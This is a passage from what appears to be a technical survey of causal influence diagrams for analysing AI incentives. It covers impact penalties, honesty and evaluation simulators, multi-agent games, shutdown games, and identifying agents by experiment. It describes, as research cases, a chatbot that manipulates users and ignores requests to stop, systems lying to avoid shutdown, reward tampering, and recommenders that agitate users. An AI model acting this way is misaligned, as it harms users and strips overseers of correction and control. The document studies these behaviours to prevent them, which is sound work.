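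Carey defines a broader concept that covers these cases. An *impact incentive* concerns an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps it to gain utility or is a mere side effect. To make this precise, choose a baseline policy $\bar\pi$, such as one that always shows neutral posts. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ makes $X$ differ from its baseline value in at least one case:

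$$X_{\pi^*}(\varepsilon)\neq X_{\bar\pi}(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for some }\varepsilon.$$

An impact incentive can exist even if the variable isn't on a path to utility. In the modified recommender, the path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive on opinion, but the impact incentive remains. A designer can rule out an impact incentive from the graph if no directed path leads from the decision to the variable, but deleting arrows that leave the variable doesn't guarantee that the incentive is gone.

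### Penalising change

An *impact measure* deals with side effects directly. It compares a variable with its baseline value and subtracts a penalty from the agent's utility for any difference:

$$\mathcal{U}'=\mathcal{U}-\lambda\cdot\text{distance}(X,\,X_{\bar\pi}).$$

In the modified recommender, provocative posts get a real click rate of 0.50 and neutral ones 0.30. Any penalty above 0.20 for agitating a user who would otherwise have been calm makes the neutral post the better choice, whatever the reason for the agitation.

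On the diagram, though, the penalty adds an arrow from $X$ to utility. If the agent can affect $X$, there is now a directed path from the decision through $X$ to utility, even if there was none before. Suppose a recommender's click rates don't depend on its users' political views, so it has no incentive to influence them. As a precaution, the designer subtracts 0.25 from the utility whenever a user's view differs from the one they held when they joined. One user then changes their mind after talking to a friend. An ordinary post gets a click rate of 0.30 from this user, while a post arguing for the old view gets 0.20 but changes their mind back. With the penalty, the ordinary post is worth $0.30-0.25=0.05$ and the persuasive one 0.20. The penalty has therefore created an incentive to talk users out of their new opinions.

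A better baseline helps with this user but doesn't remove the incentive. If the designer compares the user's views with a forecast of what they would have come to think without the system, there is no penalty when the user changes their mind as forecast. But if the user doesn't change their mind as forecast, the system has an incentive to persuade them to.

Carroll and colleagues accept that blindly optimising for closeness to initial preferences would produce a system that acts to keep people the same. They combine several baselines to soften this effect. But their simulated users pick items according to their current preferences, so the recommender can still raise its score by keeping those preferences close to the baselines. Farquhar and colleagues' objective avoids this by taking the variable out of the calculation. In the example of the changed mind, a recommender using that objective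 would compare 0.30 with 0.20 and show the ordinary post.

Whether an incentive to control the variable is a problem depends on whether anyone can say what its value should be. For the person standing by the river, the right value is clear. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a penalty of 11 for barging would stop the ordinary agent. If the penalty continued for as long as the person was in the water, it would also give an agent that could help a reason to pull them out. The path-specific agent would take the short way and leave them there. So a penalty suits a variable with a value worth protecting, especially if accidents could harm it. A path-specific objective is better for reasonably stable opinions and preferences, where the designer doesn't want the system to aim for any particular value. If people can withhold the system's output or restrict it to a safe list, its objective may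 need less change.

### Does training produce the redesigned objective?

All of these remedies change a system's training objective, and the analysis assumes that the trained system maximises that objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a limit on this assumption for systems that answer questions. It studies how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

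One of its examples is a system that judges whether pieces of code are correct. During training, a human engineer evaluates each judgement. In the diagram, the system's utility depends on its answer and on the engineer's evaluation. If the engineer can't observe directly whether the code is correct, the system's reward can depend only on what the engineer believes. Two kinds of system could do well:

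- An honest system gives the answer that it considers most likely to be true.
- An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the engineer would believe.

If the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, a simulator earns more reward. The paper proves that every *robustly capable* agent, one that chooses an optimal policy under any change in the environment's probabilities, will then be a simulator.

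The main theorem concerns a more favourable case, in which every evaluation during training is correct but the engineer would make mistakes on some other code, such as code with cleverly hidden faults. The two systems give identical answers on the training data and earn identical rewards, so a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either one. They differ only later, on the code with hidden faults, where an honest answer is most useful.

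The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem doesn't establish whether honesty is one of the easy ones. The proofs assume that the developers and the system model the world with the same variables, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. Unlike the main theorem, the result about learnable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects nothing else that the reward depends on, which excludes self-fulfilling prophecies.

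The argument rests on a lemma that also applies to objectives other than honesty. If two objectives have the same optimal policies on all of the training data, an indifferent training strategy may produce a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Suppose a designer trains the recommender with opinion held at calm, but only on users whom no post could agitate. Ordinary clicks and the path-specific objective both favour the neutral post for these users, by 0.30 to 0.25, so a system that had learned to maximise ordinary clicks would choose the same posts as one that had learned the path-specific objective. With users who can be agitated, it would provoke them. The training data therefore has to include cases where the old and new objectives favour different actions. For a recommender, these cases are users who can be agitated, for whom the counterfactual estimates the designer needs are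 hardest to obtain.

Some questions have no such cases, because nobody can evaluate the answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests research on feedback based on a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, an approach its theorem does not rule out. The 2019 forum discussion of counterfactual oracles raised a similar point. A system that minimises its true error behaves the same as one that minimises the number the grader reports, until the second finds a way to tamper with the grader. Telling them apart before then might require examining their internal workings.

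## What changes with several decisions or several agents?

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at a later decision can depend on what it chose earlier. In an example from Carey, an agent tries to open a combination lock by setting two digits in turn. The code is 9-9, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. If it sets the first digit to 9, the second digit determines whether the lock opens, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that digit at its second decision. If it sets the first digit to 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the agent no longer has that incentive.

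The tests in the earlier sections assume that everything outside the decision follows fixed probabilities. When an agent makes several decisions, an analyst applying the tests to one of them therefore has to specify the policy the agent follows at the others. Once that policy is fixed, the other decisions act like chance nodes and the one-decision definitions apply again.

### Four versions of an incentive

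Carey distinguishes four versions of an incentive, based on which policies at the other decisions produce it. The table applies them to the second digit of the lock and to two invented variations. In the first variation, the agent can start by using a key that opens the same lock. In the second, the key opens a different safe, worth 2.

| The incentive is present under | Lock only | Key to the same lock | Key to a better safe |
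|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy | No | No | No |
| Every optimal policy | Yes | No | No |
| At least one optimal policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least one policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each version implies the ones below it, because every optimal policy is a possible policy and at least one optimal policy always exists. The two middle rows are about fully trained systems, while the top and bottom rows also cover systems that perform badly. The difference could matter to someone who checks a system during training, because an agent that still dials 8 first has nothing to gain from the second digit. The incentive would appear only once the agent had learned the first digit.

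The one-decision tests can still rule incentives out. The analyst replaces every decision except one with a chance node and runs the test on the resulting diagram. A chance node can have any probabilities, so it can represent any policy. If no probabilities produce the incentive, no policy does either, and all four versions are absent. At the second decision, for example, the agent can't have any version of an instrumental control incentive on the first digit, because that digit is already set.

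When the test does not rule an incentive out, it guarantees only that the weakest version is possible. Suppose an agent pulls two levers left or right, sees the first lever's position before pulling the second, and is rewarded if they match. If a coin flip set the first lever, every optimal policy would have to respond to it, so the one-decision test does not rule out a response incentive. But the agent can plan to pull both levers to the left without looking at the first. It needs to respond to the first lever only under some policies, such as choosing that lever's position at random.

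### Memory and the order of decisions

Value of information compares the best policies for all the decisions together, with and without one information link, so it doesn't come in four versions. Memory complicates it. An agent has *perfect recall* if, at each decision, it knows all of its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them. In the diagrams used here, an agent remembers something only if an arrow shows it, so perfect recall requires many arrows.

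A weaker condition, *solubility*, is enough for the main result. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be put in an order such that the agent can work out the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed at the earlier ones. To check this on the graph, add a node $\Pi^j$ to stand for the rule at each decision $D^j$, with an arrow into that decision. For every decision $D^i$ and every earlier $D^j$, the diagram must satisfy

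$$\Pi^j \perp U_{D^i}\mid \{D^i\}\cup \mathrm{Pa}_{D^i},$$

where $U_{D^i}$ stands for the utility nodes downstream of $D^i$. The agent can then find an optimal policy by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

For soluble diagrams, Lauritzen and Nilsson's procedure repeats the one-decision test and deletes useless links until no useless links remain. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final diagram. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that this procedure is a complete test for value of information in soluble diagrams, meaning that an observation of a chance node can have positive value if and only if its link survives.

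The test must be repeated because deleting one link can make another useless. Suppose the calorie system first writes a summary of the step count and then recommends an intake, when it can see both the summary and the count. At first, the count passes the test for the summary decision, since it is evidence about activity and the summary might affect the recommendation. But the summary adds nothing for a system that already sees the count, so we delete the link from the summary to the recommendation. The summary can then no longer affect fitness, so we also delete the link from the count to the summary.

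The matching game that proved the one-decision test complete no longer works here. If the first decision sees a coin and the payoff depends on whether the second decision matches it, a second decision that also sees the coin can do the job alone. Van Merwijk and colleagues' solution is to make the second decision depend on what the first one did. Here is a card game with the structure they use:

1. Two cards lie face down in positions 0 and 1. Each is red or black with equal probability. A fair coin also shows 0 or 1, and both decisions see it.
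2. The first decision picks a card, and the second decision sees its colour.
3. The second decision names a position and a colour. The agent gets one point if the card in that position has that colour, and another if the position matches the coin.

An agent that sees the coin at both decisions turns over the card the coin indicates and always scores 2. If the agent can't see the coin at the first decision, it may as well always pick card 0. Half the time this is the right card and the agent scores 2. The other half, its best option is to name position 1 and guess the colour, which scores 1.5 on average. Its overall average is 1.75, so seeing the coin at the first decision is worth 0.25, even though the agent sees it later. With more decisions, the proof links many such games together in a tree, so that at each decision the agent has a reason to pass on what the earlier decisions require.

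The theorem covers observations of chance nodes but not memories of earlier decisions. With the two levers, for example, the link from the first lever to the second survives the deletions, but it has no value whatever the numbers are, because an agent can always plan its first move in advance.

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to a robot that receives a suggested action from a person at each step. The test does not remove the link from each suggestion to the robot's action, so the suggestions may be worth observing. This result makes precise an earlier claim that such a robot can learn about its reward from the suggestions it receives.

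### Messages to a later self

Remembering an earlier decision is not always worthless. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give a small example with these paths:

- coin → first choice → second choice → payoff
- coin → payoff

The agent gets 1 if its second choice matches the coin. When it makes that choice, it can see its first choice but not the coin. If it matches its first choice to the coin and then repeats that choice, it always gets 1. Without the link between the choices, it gets 0.5 on average. The link was worth nothing in the lever example, but here it is worth 0.5 because the agent has forgotten the coin's result and can recover it from the first choice.

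This diagram isn't soluble. The second choice should copy the first if the first copies the coin, and reverse it if the first reverses the coin. Either pair of rules works, but the agent can't work out the best rule for either choice without first fixing the rule for the other.

A designer who hides an input from one decision should check what the other decisions can see. Suppose a hiring system scores applicants in one step and uses the scores to select applicants in another. The designer lets the scoring step use gender to correct for a biased test but hides gender from the selection step. If both steps serve the same objective and gender helps predict it, the score can pass information about gender to the selection step.

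Such messages also make it hard to prove a test complete, because another decision may convey the same information as the observation. Carey, Lee and Evans sometimes prevent this by giving a decision so few options that it can't carry an extra message, or by adding noise. In one of their games, the agent then gets an expected utility of 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it. But when they add two more decisions to the diagram, the agent can spread the hidden value across them and recover it later. It then gets the maximum of 11 without the observation, so the observation adds nothing.

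The answer is only partly known. The most powerful sound test for forgetful diagrams, from Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 paper, classifies an observation as useless only if the diagram meets several conditions. Carey and colleagues prove that the first condition can't simply be dropped. They show that every observation is valuable under some choice of numbers in any diagram where every decision can affect utility, every observation passes the ordinary connection test, and the first condition fails for every observation. The diagram with the coin is one example. It is unknown whether the other conditions are also necessary, so the test may or may not be complete.

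Nobody appears to have closed this gap in 2025 or 2026. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) models how an agent forms its memories, including what it gives up to do so. The model suits agents that choose what to remember, but it doesn't provide a test for which memories are worth having, and so far it covers only one agent.

### Diagrams with several agents

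The forgetful agent is much like two people who share a goal and need to agree on a code. For agents with different goals, Koller and Milch introduced *multi-agent influence diagrams* in 2003 as a compact way to represent and solve games. These diagrams assign each decision node and each utility node to one agent. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of an adversary, whose move the multi-agent diagram treats as a strategic decision.

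Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use a job market as their example. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to hire them. The payoffs are:

- The worker gets 5 for a job. Studying costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy person 2.
- The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker. It loses 2 if it hires a lazy one and 1 if it turns a hard worker away.

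When there are several agents, the optimal policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual replacement for an optimal policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

Koller and Milch also gave a test for which policies an agent needs to think about. The rule at a decision $D'$ is *strategically relevant* to a decision $D$ if changing that rule could change which rule is best at $D$. On the graph, add a node $\Pi_{D'}$ with an arrow into $D'$ and check whether

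$$\Pi_{D'}\not\perp U_D\mid\{D\}\cup\mathrm{Pa}_D,$$

where $U_D$ now includes only the utilities of the agent that makes decision $D$. This is the condition used for solubility, applied across agents. In the job market, the worker needs to know whom the firm will hire, and the firm needs to know which workers go to university in order to tell what a degree means. Neither problem can be solved first. If the firm could see temperament directly, education would tell it nothing more of use. It could settle its hiring rule without thinking about the worker's, and the worker could then respond to that rule.

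### When the incentive depends on the equilibrium

Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. A firm that knows nothing about an applicant then does best to hire them, for an expected payoff of $0.5\times 3-0.5\times 2=0.5$. The arithmetic gives at least two equilibria:

- Nobody studies, and the firm hires everybody.
- Everybody studies, and the firm hires only graduates. A worker who skipped university would save 1 or 2 but lose a job worth 5. The firm has no reason to change its rule, because every applicant has a degree.

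In the first equilibrium, studying has no effect on hiring, so the worker has no instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision. In the second, the worker studies in order to be hired, so the incentive is present. The diagram and the numbers are the same in both equilibria, so they are not enough to determine whether the worker has the incentive. The analyst has to ask whether it is present in every equilibrium or only in some, much as with Carey's four versions. If it is present only in some, predicting what the agents will do requires further evidence about which equilibrium they are in.

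Hammond and colleagues' *causal games* are multi-agent influence diagrams with causal arrows. An analyst can use them to ask precisely what an intervention would do in every equilibrium or in at least one. The diagrams also include a node for the rule or probabilities that govern each variable. Arrows between these nodes show what each agent takes into account when it chooses its policy, so the diagram can represent agents who adapt to an intervention.

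For example, the university might make its course harder, so that studying lowers a lazy worker's payoff by 6. In the equilibrium where everybody was studying, lazy workers would stop, because a job adds only 5 to their payoff. A degree would then identify the hard workers exactly, and the firm's expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. In the equilibrium where nobody was studying, nothing would change. An analyst who held the workers' policy fixed would miss the firm's gain in the first case.

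Carey points out that tests designed for a single agent can go wrong in both directions when there are several agents. They may fail to exclude an incentive that could not arise with a rational opponent. In the version of the job market where the firm sees temperament, a test that treats the firm as a chance node has to allow for a firm that rewards degrees anyway, so it can't rule out the worker's incentive to influence hiring. But a firm that maximises its payoff hires exactly the hard workers, so having a degree doesn't affect who gets a job.

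The one-decision test can also miss an incentive that exists, which is more worrying for safety because a designer might rely on a guarantee that doesn't hold. The firm decides whether to hire after the worker has chosen whether to study, so no directed path runs from hiring to education, and the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on education. But suppose the course is hard, nobody is studying, and the firm can announce in advance that it will hire only graduates. Hard workers will then enrol, and the firm will get 1.5 instead of 0.5. The firm can influence education because workers know its policy, and the original diagram doesn't show that knowledge.

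Carey leaves a full analysis of incentives among several agents to future work, and van Merwijk and colleagues also list it as an open extension. In related work, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) note in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that there has been little research on causality in strategic settings. They build a game from a causal model by treating each agent's move as an intervention on a variable that the agent controls. This lets them reason about the effects of strategies but doesn't provide a graphical test for incentives.

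### Shutdown games

A person who can switch off an AI system and the system itself are two parties whose choices affect each other. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model this case with a kind of diagram that Carey's thesis calls a *shutdown game*. The system makes two decisions, one before the person's instruction and one after it:

first decision → instruction → second decision → shutdown → human utility.

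The person's instruction is a chance node rather than a player's decision. It can follow any rule, so the results don't depend on the person being rational. Shutdown has its own node because a system that decides to stop may still fail to, for instance if it has already created other agents that keep working.

The example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can manipulate the user during the conversation, and when the user asks it to stop, it can open a new chat window instead. If the chatbot continues, the half of users who value the conversation get a utility of 1 and the other half get −1. If it shuts down, everybody gets 0. Users who haven't been manipulated ask it to stop exactly when they don't value the conversation, while manipulated users ask it to stop exactly when they do.

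| Before the instruction | After the instruction | Expected human utility |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate | Follows it | 0.5 |
| Doesn't manipulate | Does the opposite | −0.5 |
| Manipulates | Follows it | −0.5 |
| Manipulates | Does the opposite | 0.5 |

As with the lock, neither decision can be judged without the other, and the chatbot's incentives at one decision also depend on what it does at the other. If it ignores requests to stop, it gains no extra conversation by talking users out of making them. If a designer makes it obey but still rewards it for long conversations, it has a reason to influence whether users ask it to stop. Fixing only the second decision can therefore create an incentive at the first.

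### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that together are enough to protect the person. A response incentive on the instruction is not enough. Here $H=0$ is a request to shut down, $S=0$ is shutdown, $U$ is human utility, and $U_{S=0}$ is the value $U$ would take if the system shut down.

*Obedience* means that the system always shuts down when asked:

$$P^\pi(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1.$$

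The intervention makes this demanding because the system has to shut down even if the request comes in circumstances where this person would never normally make it.

The person is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be better off with the system shut down. They may also request it at other times. The system's behavior must ensure that the person is vigilant, so it cannot, for example, lie to avoid a shutdown request. Someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant without knowing anything, but better information about what the system will do lets a person be vigilant with fewer requests.

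*Caution* closes a loophole. Suppose a system makes itself so indispensable that switching it off would cost people 10, and then behaves in a way that costs them 5. A vigilant person would rightly leave it running, and an obedient system would never receive a request. A cautious system avoids this because people can shut it down without ending up below zero on average:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]\ge 0.$$

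If all three conditions hold, the system does not harm the person on average. The proof divides the situations the person might face into two groups. In some, the person would be better off with the system shut down. A vigilant person asks for this and an obedient system complies, so they get the utility of shutdown. In all the others, letting the system continue is at least as good as shutting it down. Averaging over both groups gives

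$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[U]\ge\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]\ge 0,$$

where the second inequality is caution. The guarantee covers only average utility, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that it leaves room for some manipulation. A system could cure cancer and at the same time manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the benefit outweighed the harm.

The manipulative chatbot in the last row of the chatbot table works out what its users value and acts on it while defying what they say. It is as good for them as the chatbot in the first row, but if they came to care only about being obeyed, they would be better off with it shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that a system has both obedience and vigilance if and only if it remains at least as good as shutdown under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant.

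### Can a designer meet the conditions?

Carey and Everitt use the three conditions to compare several proposals for making systems accept shutdown. *Utility indifference* gives the system a compensating reward when it is told to stop, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the instruction. But the system plans its first decision as if the instruction will never come, so it may create other agents that nobody can shut down.

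*Causal indifference* fixes this by applying a path-specific objective to the instruction. With $R^N$ as the normal reward and $R^S$ as a reward for shutting down, the system maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N\mid do(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S\mid do(H=0)].$$

The agent prepares for both instructions and gains nothing from making either more likely. It also gains nothing from telling the person what they need to know to give the right instruction, so vigilance isn't guaranteed.

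In a third approach, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the system maximises the person's utility, which it learns about by watching what the person does. As with uninfluenceable reward modelling, a system that starts with mistaken beliefs may ignore the instruction that would correct it.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any given reward subject to all three conditions, so it is safe by construction whenever some policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the person's true utility, and a designer who knew that utility could have the system maximise it directly, with little need for a shutdown instruction. A designer who doesn't know it would have to approximate the two conditions, perhaps by having other AI systems debate a plan's merits in front of the person, or by penalising effects that are large or hard to reverse. The guarantee requires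 vigilance with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of that.

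## Where does the diagram come from, and what if it is wrong?

Every guarantee so far depends on the diagram being right. The designer of a machine-learning system knows part of the diagram because they choose the system's inputs, which determine the information links, and what training rewards, which usually determines the utility node. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues offer this as a partial answer to the complaint that causal structure is hard to know. The remaining arrows are claims about the world, such as that people's opinions affect what they click on, and a modeller can get these wrong.

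According to Carey, the graphical tests work best when an expert knows what affects what but not how strongly. Someone who knows less can't draw the diagram, while someone who knows much more, perhaps from many experiments, may be able to calculate directly whether a system is fair or safe without the graph.

### Choosing variables and arrows

A test can flag only the variables in the diagram, so the modeller has to include whatever the designer wants to protect, along with the decision and the objective. Common causes of those variables belong in the diagram too. In the grade-predictor example, leaving out a family's region of origin would hide why postcode and race are correlated. Intermediate steps are optional, so an arrow from posts to clicks can stand for a long chain of events in a user's head, but the designer then can't use the diagram to study any link in that chain.

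For each pair of variables, the modeller asks whether changing one could change the other while everything else in the diagram stays fixed. For arrows into a decision, the modeller asks instead what the agent can observe when it chooses, which is easily confused with what it has learned in general. Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a person may override, and they drew an arrow from the override to the agent's policy because a trained agent adapts to the way people override it. A reader could wrongly take that arrow to mean that the agent sees whether a particular action will be overridden before choosing it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) redraws the diagram without the arrow.

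### Same probabilities, different verdicts

Data alone may not determine which arrows belong in the diagram. The appendix to Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper has two pairs of diagrams where both diagrams in a pair fit exactly the same probabilities but lead to different conclusions about incentives.

Two diagrams can predict the same data but disagree about whether a variable affected by the decision also affects utility. For example, the logs of the recommender that provokes its users contain only calm users who see neutral posts and click at a rate of 0.30, and agitated users who see provocative posts and click at a rate of 0.50. One modeller draws an arrow from opinions to clicks, while another leaves it out and assumes that the click rate depends on the post alone. Both models predict the same data under every policy the recommender could follow, so more logs cannot be used to tell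 which is right. Only the diagram with the arrow admits an instrumental control incentive on opinions. If opinions do affect clicks, the modeller who left out the arrow will wrongly conclude that the recommender has no such incentive.

The other pair of diagrams differs only in the direction of one arrow. In both, a kitchen robot reads an order slip and earns 1 for cooking the dish on it. Customers choose between two dishes with equal probability, and the slip always matches the choice. A modeller who reverses the arrow, so that the slip determines the choice, gets the same probabilities. With the correct arrow, changing a customer's choice changes the slip and therefore what the robot cooks, so the choice has a response incentive. With the reversed arrow, changing the choice affects nothing else, so the diagram admits neither a response incentive nor positive value of control on the choice.

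### Causes relative to decisions

All four of these diagrams are causal under an older, weaker definition, which requires only that everything a decision can affect lies downstream of it. Elsewhere in the diagram, the arrows need only fit the probabilities. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, don't want to assume more because the stronger definition relies on interventions that set one variable from outside and directly affect no others. They argue that nobody can recognise such an intervention without already knowing the causes.

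Suppose we want to know whether feeling wealthy makes someone happy, so we give them a large sum of stolen money and tell them where it came from. If they don't care about its origin, the gift affects their happiness only by making them feel wealthy. Most people would care, and for them the gift also affects happiness directly. We have to know what makes the person happy before we can tell whether the gift is a clean intervention on wealth.

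Heckerman and Shachter start instead from the choices that somebody could make. A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it turns out the same whatever the person chooses. A set of variables $C$ is then a cause of $x$ with respect to that decision if two conditions hold:

- Whenever two choices would leave $C$ the same, they also leave $x$ the same.
- No smaller set has this property.

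For example, a doctor's recommendation affects a patient's recovery only by affecting whether the patient takes a drug. Taking the drug is therefore a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation.

On this definition, what causes what depends on the choices available. Someone might believe that gender causes breast cancer when the choice is microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception, but not when it is a sex-change operation at birth. A change in race is similarly ambiguous in the grade predictor example. The response incentive on race concerns a change early enough in life to affect which school a student attends. Changing only the race recorded on the application form would not affect the student's school or predicted grade.

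Even the direction of an arrow can depend on the choice. In a gas cylinder with a movable top, we can either put weights on the top to set the pressure, which then determines the volume, or fix the top at a certain height to set the volume, which then determines the pressure, but we can't do both at once.

Ordinary influence diagrams can also omit effects of a decision. When someone bets on a fair coin, the chance of winning is one half whichever side they pick, so an analyst may leave out the arrow from the bet to the win. Yet for any given toss, the bet determines whether the person wins. Heckerman and Shachter's remedy is *canonical form*, in which each variable the decision can affect is an exact function of its own parents, and all uncertainty lies in variables the decision cannot affect. In the drug example, one such variable records whether the patient follows recommendations, defies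 them, always takes the drug or never takes it.

Dawid objected in 2002 that this forces a modeller to specify exact relationships they may know nothing about, and that their guesses can change the answers to counterfactual questions. The two gardens in the first section, which no experiment could tell apart, show how this can happen. The same objection applies to structural causal influence models.

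The weaker definition is enough for choosing between options, because only the effects of those options matter, but analysing incentives requires more, because response incentives and value of control concern changes that no decision in the diagram makes. Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram becomes fully causal under the weaker definition if the modeller gives every variable an extra decision node that can set it. Naming these decisions also answers Heckerman and Shachter's question about which change the modeller has in mind.

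### One system, two diagrams

Even when every arrow is right, a modeller still has to decide which part of the system is the agent. In an example that Carey credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a Q-learner acts only once. A Q-learner uses experience to estimate the reward $Q(s,d)$ that each action $d$ will bring in each state $s$, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The modeller can draw this Q-learner as maximising either the reward or its own estimate.

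| | Drawn as maximising reward | Drawn as maximising its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Utility node | Reward | $Q(s,d)$ |
| Path from action to utility | action → next state → reward | action → estimate |
| Instrumental control incentive on the next state | Possible | Ruled out |
| Impact incentive on the next state | Possible | Possible |

For example, suppose the Q-learner is the recommender and the next state is the user's opinion. The system has learned estimates of 0.30 for neutral posts and 0.50 for provocative ones, so it shows provocative posts. If we hold the user's opinion at calm, the actual click rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25, so the reward diagram has an instrumental control incentive. The estimate stays at 0.50 because it is stored in the system's memory, so the other diagram has no such incentive.

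The physical system is the same in both cases and agitates the same users. Carey points out that the system's influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective however we draw the diagram. The impact incentive remains after the redrawing because it covers side effects. But a designer who checked only for instrumental control incentives could clear almost any learning system by drawing the agent's boundary tightly enough.

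Conversely, one diagram can fit two different systems. Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Kenton and colleagues observe that the diagram of this design doesn't show where the model came from. If engineers trained it on ordinary click data, as is common, its predictions already include the effect of agitating people. The system will then still provoke users, although its diagram has no path from opinions to utility. Everitt and colleagues had a different kind of model in mind, but a reader can't tell that from the diagram.

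### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* proposes to settle such questions by experiment. It informally defines an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price.

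To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism* node for each variable. This node represents the rule by which the variable depends on its parents. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first rule changes the second.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with probability

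$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.7,$$

compared with 0.3 if it heads left. An experimenter can then identify the decision and the utility as follows:

1. Change where the cheese usually is, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. Either change makes left the better choice, and a mouse that has had time to learn will switch. Its policy therefore depends on both mechanisms.
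2. Hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.
3. Restore the link between position and cheese, but make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it goes. The mouse stops adapting to the location of the cheese, so it had been adapting for the sake of its choice's effects.

The algorithm marks a variable as a utility if some policy adapts to its mechanism even when the variable affects nothing further. It marks a variable as a decision if the variable's own mechanism adapts in this way but stops adapting once the variable has no effects. It finds the other arrows by changing one mechanism or variable at a time while holding the rest fixed.

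The same kind of experiment distinguishes the two recommenders with user models. Suppose provocative posts stopped agitating people. A model trained on ordinary click data would, after retraining, predict a click rate of 0.25 for provocative posts instead of 0.50, and its recommender would switch to neutral posts. That recommender's policy depended on how people react to provocation, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign of goal-directed influence. A model that always predicts the clicks of a calm user would give 0.25 before and after the change, and its recommender would show neutral posts throughout.

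They conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism except a policy depends on other mechanisms. The diagram that shows the Q-learner maximising its estimate fails this condition, because the estimates come from experience and would change if users reacted differently. The modeller therefore has reason to distrust that diagram, whatever incentives it shows.

### What the experiments leave to judgement

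The method finds agents only among the variables that the modeller supplies, so the level of detail still matters. Christiano had raised a similar objection in 2019 about *actor-critic* systems, in which a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. In one seemingly reasonable diagram, where the actor is not an agent, neither the state nor the reward has an instrumental control incentive, although the system is clearly trying to influence both. The algorithm finds two agents in this system, an actor that maximises the critic's score and a critic that maximises accuracy, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. In a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one decision-maker, the test finds the expected incentives. Kenton and colleagues consider both the two-agent diagram and the coarser one accurate.

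A modeller must also decide whether the process that created a system is part of it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it as before, so by this definition the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. For a designer worried about goal-directed behaviour, the system to model often includes training.

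Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed order, only decisions may adapt for the sake of their effects, and the experimenter must be able to set any mechanism to any exact rule. An experimenter may be able to do this in a software simulation but can't set how real people respond to posts, so for a deployed recommender the method is mainly a thought experiment. Carey adds that the method is sensitive to which variables the modeller regards as mechanisms.

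### Missing arrows

In the Super Mario example from the section on influence, a certain sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent could in principle use this to tamper with its own reward function. A diagram without an arrow from the moves to the code would wrongly rule out an instrumental control incentive on the code.

The test for value of control still flags the code if the diagram includes it with an arrow to the reward. If the diagram omits the code, no test can flag it.

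An unnecessary arrow is usually a smaller mistake. Adding an arrow never removes a directed path, so it can cause a false alarm about an instrumental control incentive but can't hide a real one. When in doubt, a cautious modeller should draw the arrow, though a diagram with every conceivable arrow rules out almost nothing. Information links are an exception. If the designer of the calorie system wrongly assumed that the system observes the step count, the distance estimate would appear worthless, when it is in fact worth $0.74-0.5=0.24$ to a system with no other observations.

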